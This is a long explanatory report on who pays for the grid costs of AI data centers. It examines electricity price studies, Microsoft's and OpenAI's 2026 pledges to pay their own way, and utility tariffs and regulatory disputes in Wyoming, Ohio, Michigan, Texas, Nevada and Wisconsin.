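The study covers only May through October and tests what would happen if every announced project opened, which is unlikely. But fewer data centers would not reduce the effect in proportion. With only a quarter of the demand, wholesale prices still added 0.67 cents. Texas has no capacity auction, so shortages there raise energy prices directly. When Zhou and colleagues modeled the state's shortage pricing rules more closely, the wholesale part of the increase was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather and 2.34 to 2.89 cents with the weather of the other four years. Households on fixed-price contracts would not pay the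 increase until they renewed.

### How the findings fit together

The national studies cover the period through 2024, when much of the grid had spare capacity. Some conditions that kept the cost of serving new demand low have since changed. Watten and colleagues warn that long waits for gas turbines, scarce transformers, import tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar could all make new supply more expensive than existing supply. They add that planned data centers might never be built, leaving stranded assets. Either problem could turn the modest reduction they found into an increase.

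The effect on bills also depends on how a region prices its power. Where a utility owns its plants, customers pay the average cost of all of them, which limits the effect of one expensive new plant. In PJM, the regional market that includes New Jersey, the highest accepted offer sets a single price for all the power sold, so one high offer raises costs for everyone. The same data center could therefore lower bills slightly in a state with spare plants and raise them in New Jersey, and a national average would hide both effects.

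Trump's premise that data centers raise household bills was already true for PJM's customers in January 2026, but it explained much less well why electricity had become more expensive across the country. Chris Wright's flat denial that data centers were raising prices fits the national record through 2024 but not the results of PJM's capacity auctions.

### What full payment would change

Watten and colleagues argue that new equipment is temporarily expensive, but that regulators could avoid price increases entirely by charging data centers the extra cost of expanding the grid or by making them wait to connect. Charging them the extra cost should work for a utility that owns its plants and has a fixed set of costs to divide among its customers. Wholesale markets are harder because, as in the hypothetical capacity auction, the price can still rise for everyone else even when data centers pay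 in full.

The Texas study makes it possible to estimate how much would remain. The third and fifth rows of the table subtract the whole transmission charge from Zhou and colleagues' results, as if data centers paid all of it. The last column is for a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month.

| Arrangement, with 2023 weather | Increase per kWh | Increase per month |
|---|---|---|
| Data centers pay nothing toward new transmission | 1.87 cents | $18.70 |
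| They pay a share based on their demand at peak hours | 1.64 cents | $16.40 |
| They pay for all the new transmission | 1.12 cents | $11.20 |
| They pay a share, and developers can build gas plants beside data centers | 0.92 cents | $9.20 |
| They pay for all the transmission, with gas plants beside them | 0.46 cents | $4.60 |

Paying for all the new lines would remove less than a third of the increase in the main case. Putting new plants close to the data centers would help more, mostly by reducing wholesale prices, whoever paid for them. Even together, the two measures would leave more than a quarter of the increase. If gas plants beside data centers cost 50% more to build than plants elsewhere, new construction in the model is again mostly transmission.

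This supports Trump's emphasis on companies building power plants, provided that the plants are new, near the data centers and running by the time the data centers need the power. But these companies also compete with utilities for scarce turbines and transformers, so even a company that pays full price for its own turbine could make turbines more expensive for utilities that serve households.

Joseph Bowring, president of PJM's market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that data center companies cannot protect other customers from higher prices under PJM's current rules. He wants them to contract for their own generation or, if they can't, to buy capacity in a separate auction, so that their demand no longer sets the price for everyone else. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates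 asked PJM to postpone December's regular auction until it had removed data centers from the demand forecast. They warned that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily.

Other causes would still raise household prices if data centers were removed from the auctions. The monitor calculated that, without data centers' effect on capacity costs, wholesale power in PJM would have cost $106.05 per megawatt-hour in early 2026, which is still a third more than it cost a year before.

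## Microsoft's promise to pay its way

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president and vice chair, presented the company's plan in Washington on January 13, 2026, the morning after Trump's post. In *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, he made five commitments to communities where Microsoft has data centers. The company would pay enough to keep its data centers from raising local electricity prices, replenish more water than it uses, create jobs for residents, add to the local tax base, and fund AI training and nonprofits. Smith wanted to put these commitments into practice in the first half of 2026.

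Smith told GeekWire that Microsoft had been working on the plan since September. Residents near its Wisconsin site wanted to talk about jobs when he visited in 2024, but by October 2025 their concerns were electricity prices and water. Local opposition had become one of the main obstacles to building, and Smith called the new approach "both the right thing to do and the smart thing to do." Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected the plan to put pressure on Microsoft's rivals, according to Latitude Media's *Microsoft to pay its own way for power hungry data centers*.

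Smith said some people wanted the public to help pay for AI's electricity because everyone would benefit from AI. He called this "both unfair and politically unrealistic" when technology companies were so profitable. He attributed recent price increases partly to inflation, supply shortages and overdue grid repairs, and did not list data centers among the causes. Like Trump, he promised to prevent a harm without saying it had already happened.

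No other large cloud company had gone this far, according to Power Magazine's *Microsoft Commits to Full Electricity Cost Recovery in Data Center Communities*. Microsoft was asking regulators to change how they set rates. A month earlier, Amazon had defended its existing rates with a study it commissioned from E3, which found that the Amazon data centers it examined more than covered their costs, by about $33,500 per megawatt in 2025. But E3 looked at individual sites and left out the power plants and lines that many data centers together might require.

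### Four steps on electricity

Microsoft's main step is to ask utilities and state commissions for rates "high enough to cover the electricity costs" of its data centers, including the cost of new equipment. In the invented utility example, where serving the data center costs $800 million a year, Microsoft would ask to pay 16 cents per kWh instead of the 12-cent average.

Microsoft also promises to tell utilities early how much power it expects to need, to contract for it in advance, and to pay for any transmission and substation improvements its expansion requires. Smith said the company already pays for such improvements. He also said Microsoft had contracted for 7.9 gigawatts of new generation in the Midwest's main wholesale market, more than double its current consumption. Some of that supply may take years to come online. Microsoft reports on its energy use page that 19 of the 40 gigawatts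 of renewable power it has contracted for since 2020 are running.

The third step is efficiency. Power Magazine reports that Microsoft's scheduling software has raised the share of time its AI chips are in use from 50–60% to 80–90%, and that the company has recovered about 800 megawatts of unused power from existing data centers since 2019. These savings reduce the power needed for a given amount of computing, but a company that keeps expanding will still use more electricity.

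Finally, Microsoft will lobby for faster permits and grid connections, more transmission, and new rates for large users. Faster permits and connections would help Microsoft at least as much as its neighbors.

### The arrangement in Wyoming

Smith cites Cheyenne, Wyoming, as a place where this already works. Microsoft and the utility Black Hills Energy designed a tariff together there in 2016. Microsoft expected its data center to outgrow the utility's supply, as the local system's peak demand was only 212 megawatts. The utility would normally have built a power plant and added its cost to everyone's rates.

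Microsoft was going to build generators anyway, because it kept a megawatt of backup on site for every megawatt it took from the grid. Utility Dive reported that it proposed gas turbines that could serve both as its backup and as a resource for the utility. When demand peaks, the utility can tell the data center to switch to its own turbines, which frees power for other customers. The rest of the time, the utility buys electricity on the market for Microsoft and passes it on at cost. Chris Kilpatrick, then the utility's director of rates, pointed out that Microsoft might stay in Cheyenne for only 10 or 15 years, while utilities build for 40. Because Microsoft paid for the turbines, other customers would not have to pay for them if it left. Wyoming's consumer advocate endorsed the tariff.

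The current version, Black Hills Energy's *Large Power Contract Service* (2024), contains several specific protections:

- The customer must have generation, storage or contracts equal to at least 115% of its own peak demand. If it falls short, the utility can buy more on its behalf or reduce its service.
- The utility assigns costs to each such customer individually and keeps these customers out of the calculations it uses to set other people's rates.
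- When the utility buys power for both groups at the same time, ordinary customers get the cheapest of it.
- The customer pays a fee to make up for the profit the utility would have earned by serving it in the usual way. In the tariff's worked example, for 37 megawatts, the fee averages about $2.7 million a year over 15 years.

Without the fee, the utility would have little reason to let a customer supply its own capacity.

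By June 2026, Black Hills Energy was serving about 12 data center sites and had asked for only one base rate increase in a decade, according to *How Black Hills Energy Is Preparing For Surge* (Jean, 2026). That count excludes separate adjustments for fuel and power costs. Wes Ashton, a vice president of the utility, said that data centers had helped hold rates steady but had no figure for the effect. The protection against a large customer leaving or cutting back was untested because none had yet done so. The tariff has also not been tested on projects as large as the newest ones. One proposed campus near Cheyenne would start at 2.7 gigawatts, nearly 13 times the local system's 2016 peak.

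Wyoming is good evidence that a data center can grow without pushing its costs onto households, but it is an odd model for a promise to pay higher rates. Brian Janous, then Microsoft's director of energy strategy, acknowledged that avoiding the cost of a utility-built plant would eventually save Microsoft more than it spent on its own plant. Households were protected mainly because Microsoft supplied its own capacity, and the January plan contains no general promise to do that elsewhere. The tariff also lets a customer end its service on 10 days' notice once it has met its contractual obligations, but the contracts are confidential, so the public cannot see what those obligations are.

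### How far the promise reaches

Smith limited the commitments to communities where Microsoft will "build, own, and operate" its data centers. If Microsoft rents a building or computing power from another company, the promise does not cover that company's electricity, even when Microsoft is the only customer. Microsoft's demand at a leased site could therefore raise nearby bills without breaking the promise.

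Microsoft's promise also protects fewer people than the headline suggests. The headline is that its data centers will not "increase your electricity prices," but Smith defines the goal as keeping the cost of serving data centers from being passed on to "residential customers," which leaves out shops, farms and factories.

Microsoft can ask for a higher rate, but a state commission has to approve it. The commission may prefer to average costs or may underestimate the cost of serving the data center. On its later energy page, Microsoft promises to pay its electricity costs and "our share of infrastructure costs," but somebody has to calculate that share. In the Maryland case described earlier, a company could have paid everything the federal formula assigned it without lowering what households owed.

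The largest gap in Smith's four steps is wholesale prices, which he did not mention, although the headline promise would cover them if taken literally. Microsoft's data centers in Virginia could therefore pay their way by the company's definition and still raise capacity prices across PJM, as in the hypothetical auction. The 7.9 gigawatts that Smith cited would not offset that increase, because they are in a different market.

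Smith also named nobody outside the company to check the results. Microsoft promised to publish how much water it uses in each data center region and its progress in replacing that water, but made no similar promise to publish what it pays for electricity or what it costs to serve the company. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Vows Its Data Centers Won’t Boost Consumer Power Costs* (2026) found it "unclear how Microsoft will achieve its goals."

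### The dispute over Ohio's tariff

Fifteen months before the plan, Microsoft had opposed an AEP Ohio tariff with much the same purpose. The utility, whose original proposal appears in the first section, stopped signing up new data centers in central Ohio in March 2023 while it studied whether the grid could serve them. Data center demand there rose from about 100 megawatts in 2020 to about 600 in 2024, according to Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio’s Landmark Data Center Tariff*. The utility expected 5,000 megawatts by 2030 and had inquiries for more than 30,000. In May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for special terms for data centers.

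Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta's affiliate Sidecat and the Data Center Coalition signed a proposed settlement on October 10, 2024. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, the state's advocate for households, signed a competing one two weeks later. The commission adopted AEP Ohio's version on July 9, 2025 (PUCO, 2025). *Ohio regulators turn down appeal, OK utility's data center billing plan* (Evans, 2025) describes how the companies' version differed.

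| Term | Tariff the commission adopted | What the technology companies proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | New data centers above 25 megawatts | All energy-intensive customers above 50 megawatts |
| Minimum payment | 85% of the power reserved | A lower minimum |
| Duration | Up to 12 years, with a four-year build-up | A gentler build-up |
| Leaving early | Exit fees and financial guarantees | Easier exit |

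Ohio Consumers' Counsel's *Data Centers in Ohio* (2026) argues that the companies' alternative would have shifted more costs onto household bills.

The Data Center Coalition raised some reasonable objections on the companies' side. It argued that AEP Ohio had produced no formal study showing that the tariff would make the right customers pay, and that the law barred utilities from discriminating by line of business. The commission answered that "actual, material differences" in the service justified a separate tariff. In September 2025 it rejected a challenge by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Ohio's manufacturers.

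The manufacturers, who feared that utilities would single them out next, appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, where the case was pending in February 2026. Their expert had testified that the tariff could "create several billion dollars in new costs to customers," according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025). The association also noted that AEP had told investors minimum payments were increasing its revenue. The tariff exists to collect more from data centers, so higher revenue alone does not show that other customers are worse off.

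The tariff greatly reduced the number of projects. Evans's *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* reported in February 2026 that when the utility went back to the developers behind the 30,000 megawatts of inquiries, those representing about 13,000 megawatts were willing to pay for an engineering study, and those representing only 5,642 signed contracts. AEP Ohio said that the tariff had filtered out speculative projects, as intended. The manufacturers replied that the 30,000 had never been a real forecast and that AEP had not changed the demand forecasts it gave PJM. If they are right, the tariff has not yet reduced what customers pay in PJM's capacity auctions, which depends on those forecasts. AEP Ohio had signed contracts for 12,219 megawatts before the tariff took effect, more than twice as much as it signed afterward.

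Throughout the case, the Data Center Coalition said that its industry was "committed to paying its full cost of service." The two sides disagreed less about that principle than about who should bear the risk if a data center used less power than planned or left early. Smith did not address that risk in the January plan, so Microsoft could follow the plan fully and still oppose a minimum payment like Ohio's.

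### Microsoft's record since January

Microsoft changed its position on separate rates, telling three Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren, Chris Van Hollen and Richard Blumenthal, that it would support separate rate classes for data centers. In *Warren, Senators Secure New Commitments from Big Tech on Electricity Costs* (2026), which Warren's office published nine days after Smith's announcement, the senators called this a reversal by the industry. But they warned that without other safeguards, a separate class would not protect households if a company abandoned a data center. They also complained that the companies would not disclose the rates in their utility contracts.

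Environmental groups also wanted more than a promise. In March, Sierra Club's *Just Vaporware* (2026) urged data center developers to ask state regulators to hold them accountable for their costs, and criticized Microsoft and others for looking to diesel backup generators as a main source of power. Blumenthal told Lapowsky that "there needs to be a legal guarantee." Lapowsky also cites a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate that utilities in seven states passed $4.3 billion in data center costs on to consumers in 2024.

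Smith had already addressed some of these doubts. Asked by GeekWire whether Microsoft could keep all its commitments, he replied, "we have to follow through," and said the company was adding staff and money. He also promised more openness. Technology companies had traditionally bought land under secrecy agreements to keep sellers from raising the price, and until recently Microsoft had concealed its role in a project in a Michigan township. Smith said this was "clearly not the path" forward. He did not say how much the plan would cost.

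Some of Microsoft's actions since then have little to do with who pays for the grid. In July the company published its *2026 Community Energy Program Report* (2026), which presents its community energy work as the January plan "in Action." That work began five years earlier and adds local benefits to carbon-free energy projects around the world. Scott (2026) reported in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Joins New AI Data Center Coalition* that Microsoft and other large technology companies formed a coalition in October to manage the effects of data centers. But Vaughan reported in *Why Amazon and Microsoft Are Taking Communities’ Side Against Utilities* that Microsoft, Amazon and other developers have begun siding with consumers against utilities that want the public to pay some of the costs.

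Microsoft took its most substantial step outside Wisconsin in May 2026, when it proposed a "Ratepayer Protection Tariff" to Nevada's utility commission. Under the tariff, as Utility Dive describes it, the local utility, NV Energy, would list every substation, line and power plant that a large customer needs. The customer would pay for the part built for its project, either at the start or over time, and would owe a final charge if it left before paying in full. A public accounting system would track the equipment from planning through operation. Customers could also buy power from outside suppliers, and NV Energy would count that capacity in its own plans.

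The proposal would fill several gaps in the January plan. It covers small businesses as well as households, deals with customers who leave, and gives outsiders something to check. Its infrastructure terms are stricter than Ohio's tariff in one respect, because the customer must pay the whole cost of what the utility builds for it, with no 12-year limit. Customers would also contribute to the cost of the existing system, according to Energy Central's *Has Microsoft cracked the ratepayer protection code?*. Travis Kavulla, head of policy at the energy company Base Power, thought the proposal reduced the risk of cost shifting while getting data centers power quickly.

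Much would depend on how the commission divided the costs. If part of a project benefited the whole system, NV Energy could ask to recover the cost of that part from all its customers. It could also ask later to reclassify equipment that a data center had paid for. The commission would have to approve either request, but there is no agreed way to measure who benefits. Microsoft has an interest in the outcome. It has bought land for a data center in NV Energy's territory, and the proposal would let projects that developers fund entirely in advance receive a decision within 60 days.

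Jordan Weiszhaar, who works on data center energy strategy at Microsoft, called the proposed tariff a first step toward making the company's promise "a practical, enforceable model." *The pledge to protect ratepayers from AI data center costs needs enforcement* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) likewise argues that states must turn companies' voluntary promises into binding rules. In June, Nevada's commission still had to model the tariff's effects and hear public comments before deciding whether to adopt it.

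## OpenAI's promise for its Stargate sites

On January 20, 2026, OpenAI made its promise for Stargate, its program to build 10 gigawatts of AI data centers in the United States by 2029 with the cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and other partners. In *Stargate Community* (2026), the company commits to "paying our own way on energy" so that its operations "don't increase your electricity prices." The first phrase is close to Trump's words of eight days earlier.

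OpenAI said every site would have its own plan, based on local concerns. One project might pay for its own power plants and batteries, and another for additions to the public grid. Many details of OpenAI's and Microsoft's plans were still unclear, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says It Will Pay for Energy Upgrades at Stargate Sites* (2026).

OpenAI lists three methods. It may fund the additional generation and grid upgrades its data centers need. It also promises to plan openly with utilities, regulators and grid operators, which could make their demand forecasts more accurate. Finally, it will work on running its campuses as flexible loads, which use less power when the grid is strained. OpenAI says its commitment "can be grounded in" these methods, so it has not promised to use any of them at a particular site.

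### How a flexible load saves capacity

Suppose a region's power plants can supply 10,000 megawatts and customers need all of it for only 50 hours a year. In every other hour, at least 1,000 megawatts sit idle. A 1,000-megawatt data center that never reduces its power use needs 1,000 megawatts of new plants, plus a reserve. If the data center shuts down for those 50 hours, or switches to its own batteries or generators, the existing plants are enough, and the data center still has grid power for more than 99% of the year. If it can cut its use by only 30% during those hours, the region needs 700 megawatts of new plants.

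Flexibility can also hold down the price in a capacity auction. In the earlier example, if the grid operator could count on the data center to drop its 5 megawatts at the peak, the price would stay at $50 instead of rising to $200.

But planners can do without a power plant only if they are certain the data center will cut its use for as long as a shortage lasts. A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips has a strong reason to keep them running. OpenAI promised to "develop strategies" for flexible operation, but didn't say how many megawatts it would cut, for how long, or whether a utility could require the cuts. A flexible data center also needs nearly as much fuel over the year as an inflexible one.

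### Who has to keep the promise

OpenAI and its partners first presented Stargate as a joint venture but now use the name for a range of deals that give OpenAI computing power, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Pledges To Foot Bill For Generating New Power*. Typically, one company develops the site, another owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The table shows the seven US sites in *OpenAI Stargate*, an April 2026 survey by the research group Epoch AI.

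| Site | Developer or operator | Owner of the chips | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | Gas plant on site, and the grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | Gas plant on site |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | Gas plants on site |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | New generation and storage |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | The grid |
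| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | The grid, with new batteries |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank and Foxconn | SoftBank | Probably the grid |

OpenAI therefore depends on other companies to keep much of its promise. It could write the promise into its contracts with them, but it does not mention doing so in its statement. If a bill goes unpaid, a utility can pursue only the companies that signed its contract or guaranteed the payments.

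OpenAI can also leave a site. It had planned to expand the Abilene campus to 2.1 gigawatts but dropped the expansion, and Microsoft then made a deal with Crusoe for the 900 megawatts next door. If Microsoft is only a tenant there, neither company's promise covers that electricity, because Microsoft's does not apply to leased sites.

OpenAI's largest later project has a similar structure. In August, OpenAI leased a planned 10-gigawatt campus in Ohio from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The draft terms that Pike County (2026) published for comment in November name SB Energy as the developer and OpenAI as the tenant. OpenAI would have more direct control in Georgia, where it plans to build a $20 billion data center itself (Van Brimmer, 2026, *OpenAI plans to build $20 billion data center near Georgia’s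 coast*).

### Saline Township, Michigan

OpenAI cites its Michigan campus as an example of the promise in practice, but state regulators approved the contracts for that site a month before OpenAI's statement. The utility DTE asked the Michigan Public Service Commission on October 31, 2025, to approve the two contracts, and the commission approved them on December 18. The customer in both is Green Chile Ventures, a subsidiary of Oracle.

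The campus would need up to 1,383 megawatts. Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) lists the main protections for other customers, some from the contracts and some that the commission added:

- Green Chile commits to at least 19 years of service, compared with five under DTE's usual tariff for large customers.
- It pays for at least 80% of the electricity it contracted for, even if it uses less.
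- If it closes early, it owes up to ten years' worth of those minimum payments.
- It pays for 1,383 megawatts of batteries over 15 years. DTE will own them, but Green Chile will receive whatever they earn in the wholesale market.
- DTE must absorb any cost of serving the campus that it cannot recover from Green Chile.
- In a power shortage, DTE must cut off the data center before its other customers.

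The commitment lasts longer than the 12 years Ohio's tariff allows, though Ohio's minimum payment is slightly higher, at 85%. In the Michigan Public Service Commission's *Minutes of the Regular Commission Meeting* (2025), Commissioner Shaquila Myers said the termination fees would be at least $2.3 billion under the power contract and $3.9 billion under the battery contract.

The batteries work much like a flexible load. They charge when power is plentiful and discharge when demand peaks, so the data center can keep running without adding to the peak for as long as the charge lasts. But batteries do not generate electricity, so DTE must run its existing plants more, buy power or build new plants to supply the campus year-round.

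In March 2026, the commission approved the first 332 megawatts of batteries, at three sites that DTE expects to have running by the second quarter of 2027. Michigan Public Service Commission's *In the matter of the application of DTE Electric Company* (2026) gives their average cost as $14.40 per kilowatt per month. At that price, the full 1,383 megawatts would cost about $239 million a year. DTE also expects federal tax credits worth 40% to 50% of the investment in the first three projects, so taxpayers will cover part of the cost even if ratepayers don't.

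#### What the other customers pay

The Michigan Environmental Council, the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Sierra Club are challenging the approval in court. Their *Brief of Appellants* (2026) lists the costs of serving the campus, based on DTE's own testimony.

| Cost | Amount | Who pays under DTE's plan |
|---|---|---|
| New substation | $300 million to build, and $35 million in first-year charges | The site's owner advances $40 million, and all DTE customers pay the rest through rates |
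| Transmission upgrades | $200 million to build, and $30 million in first-year charges | All customers, through a surcharge |
| Extra fuel and purchased power | Not public | All customers, through the same surcharge |
| Renewable power that state law requires | Not public | All customers, through the same surcharge |
| Batteries | Mostly confidential | The data center |

"All customers" includes the data center. DTE says the data center will pay so much toward the utility's fixed costs that other customers will be better off financially, as in the cheap-to-serve row of the invented utility example. It projects that their benefit will start near zero in 2026, reach almost $300 million in 2029 and then begin to decline.

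The public cannot check this projection because DTE blacked out much of both contracts and did not file the analysis behind the $300 million. The commission's staff viewed the full versions on a read-only website under a nondisclosure agreement. The environmental groups argue that nobody can properly test a financial model that way, because its formulas do not work in a read-only copy. The commission's chair, Dan Scripps, said at the December meeting that the staff could question DTE, test its assumptions and reproduce its results.

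DTE's published summary of one study shows other customers' delivery charges rising by almost $40 million in the first year. DTE says lower generation charges will more than make up for this once the data center reaches full load, but the increase could come first. Some customers, who buy their electricity from another supplier and pay DTE only for delivery, would pay the higher delivery charge without getting the lower generation charge. The summary is the best evidence against the commission's finding that the contracts would not raise costs for any customer.

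#### The attorney general's objections

Michigan's attorney general, Dana Nessel, represents utility customers in such cases. She asked for a contested case, a formal proceeding in which outside parties can examine the evidence and question witnesses. The commission instead decided *ex parte*, without such a hearing, in seven weeks. A rate case can take ten months. The commission received more than 5,500 public comments, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *AG Nessel on the MPSC Approving DTE’s Application* (2025). Governor Gretchen Whitmer, who appointed all three commissioners, wrote to support the contracts.

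Nessel also objected to how DTE accepted the commission's conditions. The commission had required DTE to confirm that Green Chile's payments would cover the cost of serving it, so that other customers would not have to. DTE replied that the "aggregate revenues" from the campus would cover its costs. The Michigan Attorney General's *Attorney General's Efforts to Review DTE Data Center Contracts Rejected Again* (2026) explains her concern that this wording applies to the whole 19 years. DTE could say it had kept its word even if other customers subsidized the data center at first, for example by paying an extra $50 million in the early years and saving $60 million later. The commission answered that the new wording did not change or endanger the protections.

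If Green Chile stops paying, Oracle's guarantee is the first source of payment. The contracts require a letter of credit, a bank's promise to pay, only under certain conditions tied to the customer's credit score. The environmental groups note that six weeks earlier, in a case about another utility's data center tariff, the commission had refused to accept a parent company's guarantee as the normal form of collateral. Commissioner Katherine Peretick said that the Saline collateral far exceeded the amount required in that case, and that any remaining risk "is borne by DTE and its shareholders." The groups reply that in its written order the commission merely "cautions" DTE about this liability, and a caution may be harder to enforce than a condition.

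On March 27, the Michigan Public Service Commission refused to reopen or rehear the case. In *MPSC goes big on batteries* (2026), it said that Nessel and the others had no standing to ask for a rehearing and had not identified errors or new facts that would justify one. The environmental groups point out that they were not parties to the case only because the commission had refused to hold a hearing.

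Nessel appealed in April, and she and the environmental groups filed their main arguments on August 6. The groups claim that the secretive process exposed customers to nearly $500 million in upfront costs (Davidson, 2026). They want the Michigan Court of Appeals to overturn the approval, and Nessel wants the commission to hold a full hearing.

State law lets the commission skip a hearing only if a change will not increase the cost of service to customers. The commission relies on a 1997 ruling that allowed it to approve a contract without a hearing even though the utility might later seek higher rates. The environmental groups argue that a later increase was only possible in that case, whereas DTE has already said it will include the Saline costs in its rates. They add that the 1997 court deferred to the commission's reading of the law, a practice that Michigan's Supreme Court ended in 2008.

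Even if the contracts survive, the commission must still decide how to divide many of the costs. It approved the first batteries but will decide in later rate cases how DTE recovers their cost. Nessel will then have another chance to challenge what households pay, but DTE may already have built much of the equipment.

### Milam County, Texas

OpenAI has closer ties to the developer of its Milam County campus. On January 9, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease the planned 1.2-gigawatt site from SB Energy and that it and SoftBank were each investing $500 million in the company. In return for OpenAI becoming the site's main tenant, SB Energy also gave it warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price. The warrants were worth $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to w.media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*, and SB Energy treats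 them as a discount on OpenAI's lease payments.

SB Energy plans to fund and build new generation and storage to supply most of the campus's power. pv magazine (2026) describes these as solar plants and batteries. This plan is stronger than Michigan's in one respect, because it adds generation as well as storage.

A data center campus can supply most of its own electricity over a year and still rely on the grid when power is scarcest. A 1.2-gigawatt campus running constantly would use about 10.5 billion kWh a year. Even if its own solar plants produced 60% of that, it might need the full 1.2 gigawatts from the grid on a winter night after its batteries ran down. Those hours could matter far more to Texas households than the yearly average. The plan would protect households better if the campus also agreed to use less power during those hours.

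Some of the supply may not be new, either. The industry directory Baxtel lists SB Energy's neighboring Orion solar plants as the power source for one of the buildings.

By late 2026, the plan was still unproven. Satellite images from March showed a steel frame and part of a roof on the first building, and regulatory filings indicated SB Energy would hand it over by October. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* (2026) listed no computing power online and estimated the whole campus would be ready at the end of 2028. SB Energy still describes the site as under construction and now puts its capacity at about 750 megawatts. The project may have shrunk, or the company may be measuring capacity differently.

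SB Energy has little experience with data centers. As of June, it had none in operation, and its working assets were about 2.2 gigawatts of solar power and batteries, according to Latitude Media. That experience is relevant to supplying the Milam campus but less relevant to the Ohio project, which would run almost entirely on new gas plants.

### Microsoft's promise and OpenAI's compared

OpenAI's promise is less firm than Microsoft's about how it will pay and when it will start, because OpenAI will choose a method for each site and has set no date. Microsoft also limited its promise to data centers it controls, so it has fewer partners to blame if it doesn't keep that promise.

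OpenAI's promise covers more than Microsoft's. It applies to every Stargate campus, including those that other companies own, while Microsoft left out the buildings it rents. OpenAI also offers to fund new generation and to make its campuses' electricity use flexible. Both can hold down wholesale prices, which Microsoft's Brad Smith did not mention. OpenAI also did not limit its promise to residential customers, as Smith did.

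OpenAI's and Microsoft's promises overlap in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, where Microsoft is building a campus for OpenAI. OpenAI says Microsoft's commitments apply there, so OpenAI's promise for that site depends on Microsoft keeping those commitments.

Like Microsoft, OpenAI named no outside party in January to check whether it had kept its promise. In Michigan, DTE must report every year whether its predicted savings have occurred, but the commission lets it file the report under seal.

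## The Wisconsin electricity rate for both companies' campuses

Wisconsin's regulators spent more than a year on a tariff that covers two campuses, Microsoft's in Mount Pleasant and the one in Port Washington that Vantage is building for Oracle and OpenAI. Michigan's regulators had approved the contracts for OpenAI's Saline campus in seven weeks, without a contested hearing. Microsoft and OpenAI both cited the Wisconsin tariff in January 2026 as protection for other customers. It was still a proposal then, and one of its options would have left other customers paying for part of the data centers' power plants.

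We Energies, the utility that made the proposal, has more than 1.2 million electric customers in Wisconsin. The state utility commission expected very large customers to add "half or more" to the utility's existing system within five years, according to its final order as quoted by Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group that took part in the case. The commission said it had no historical data on how customers of this size affect other customers' rates.

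### What We Energies proposed in March 2025

We Energies negotiated the terms for months before it applied to the Public Service Commission of Wisconsin. Wisconsin Public Radio reported that the negotiations were with Microsoft and Cloverleaf Infrastructure, a developer of the Port Washington campus, so Microsoft helped shape the tariff it later cited. Around the time of the filing, Microsoft had paused work on 900 acres of its Mount Pleasant site, though it said the first phase was on schedule. If We Energies had already ordered power plants for those 900 acres, it would have wanted a firm contract.

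The tariff was for customers with at least 500 megawatts of demand, enough for more than 300,000 homes. Each would sign up for particular power plants, solar farms or batteries, which We Energies calls "bespoke resources". The utility would keep their cost out of the accounts it uses to set other customers' rates, much as Black Hills Energy does in Wyoming. The customer would be responsible for a plant over its whole accounting life, or for at least 20 years for a wind or solar farm.

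Very large customers would also pay for the staff and overhead needed to serve them. Data Center Dynamics' *We Energies proposes new data center rate to shield ratepayers in Wisconsin* lists this charge as $213,118 per billing period plus $305 per megawatt of maximum demand. A 1,000-megawatt campus would pay about $518,000 per billing period, which is small compared with the cost of the power plants.

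WisBusiness' *Regulators reject proposal to have ratepayers share data center power plant costs* describes two ways data centers could pay for those plants. Under the "full-benefits" option, they would pay the whole cost of a plant and keep all its revenue, including from sales of surplus power. Under the "capacity-only" option, they would pay 75% of the construction cost. Other customers would pay the remaining 25% and all the fuel costs, and would receive the revenue from power sales in return.

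### An invented $1 billion plant

Suppose We Energies builds a $1 billion gas plant because of new data centers, which then use a third of the electricity the utility sells. The table shows how the construction cost would be split under the two options and under ordinary industrial rates, which average costs across all customers.

| Arrangement | Data centers pay | Other customers pay | Who pays for fuel and gets the sales revenue |
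|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary industrial rates | $333 million | $667 million | All customers together |
| Capacity-only option | $750 million | $250 million | Other customers |
| Full-benefits option | $1 billion | Nothing | Data centers |

The harm to other customers would be somewhat smaller than the first row shows, because under ordinary rates the data centers would also help pay for the utility's older plants.

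Whether the capacity-only option is a good deal for other customers depends on the price of power. If their $250 million share costs them $25 million a year and fuel costs $40 million, they gain money when the plant's power sells for more than $65 million a year. They would gain $25 million in a year when it sells for $90 million and lose $15 million in a year when it sells for $50 million. If the plant hardly runs, they avoid most of the fuel cost but still owe the $25 million.

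So the option would have made households and small businesses part-owners of a power plant whose profits depend on fuel and electricity prices. They might have made money, but they would have had no say in whether to invest.

### The arguments over the proposal

Richard Stasik, We Energies' vice president for regulatory affairs, testified in January 2026 that without a new tariff, data centers would pay the same rates as other large industrial customers, and everyone else would pay too much for the new plants. He estimated that even the original proposal would save other customers $1.5 billion compared with those rates, according to *Wisconsin regulators*, an article by the news site Wisconsin Watch that VernonReporter republished.

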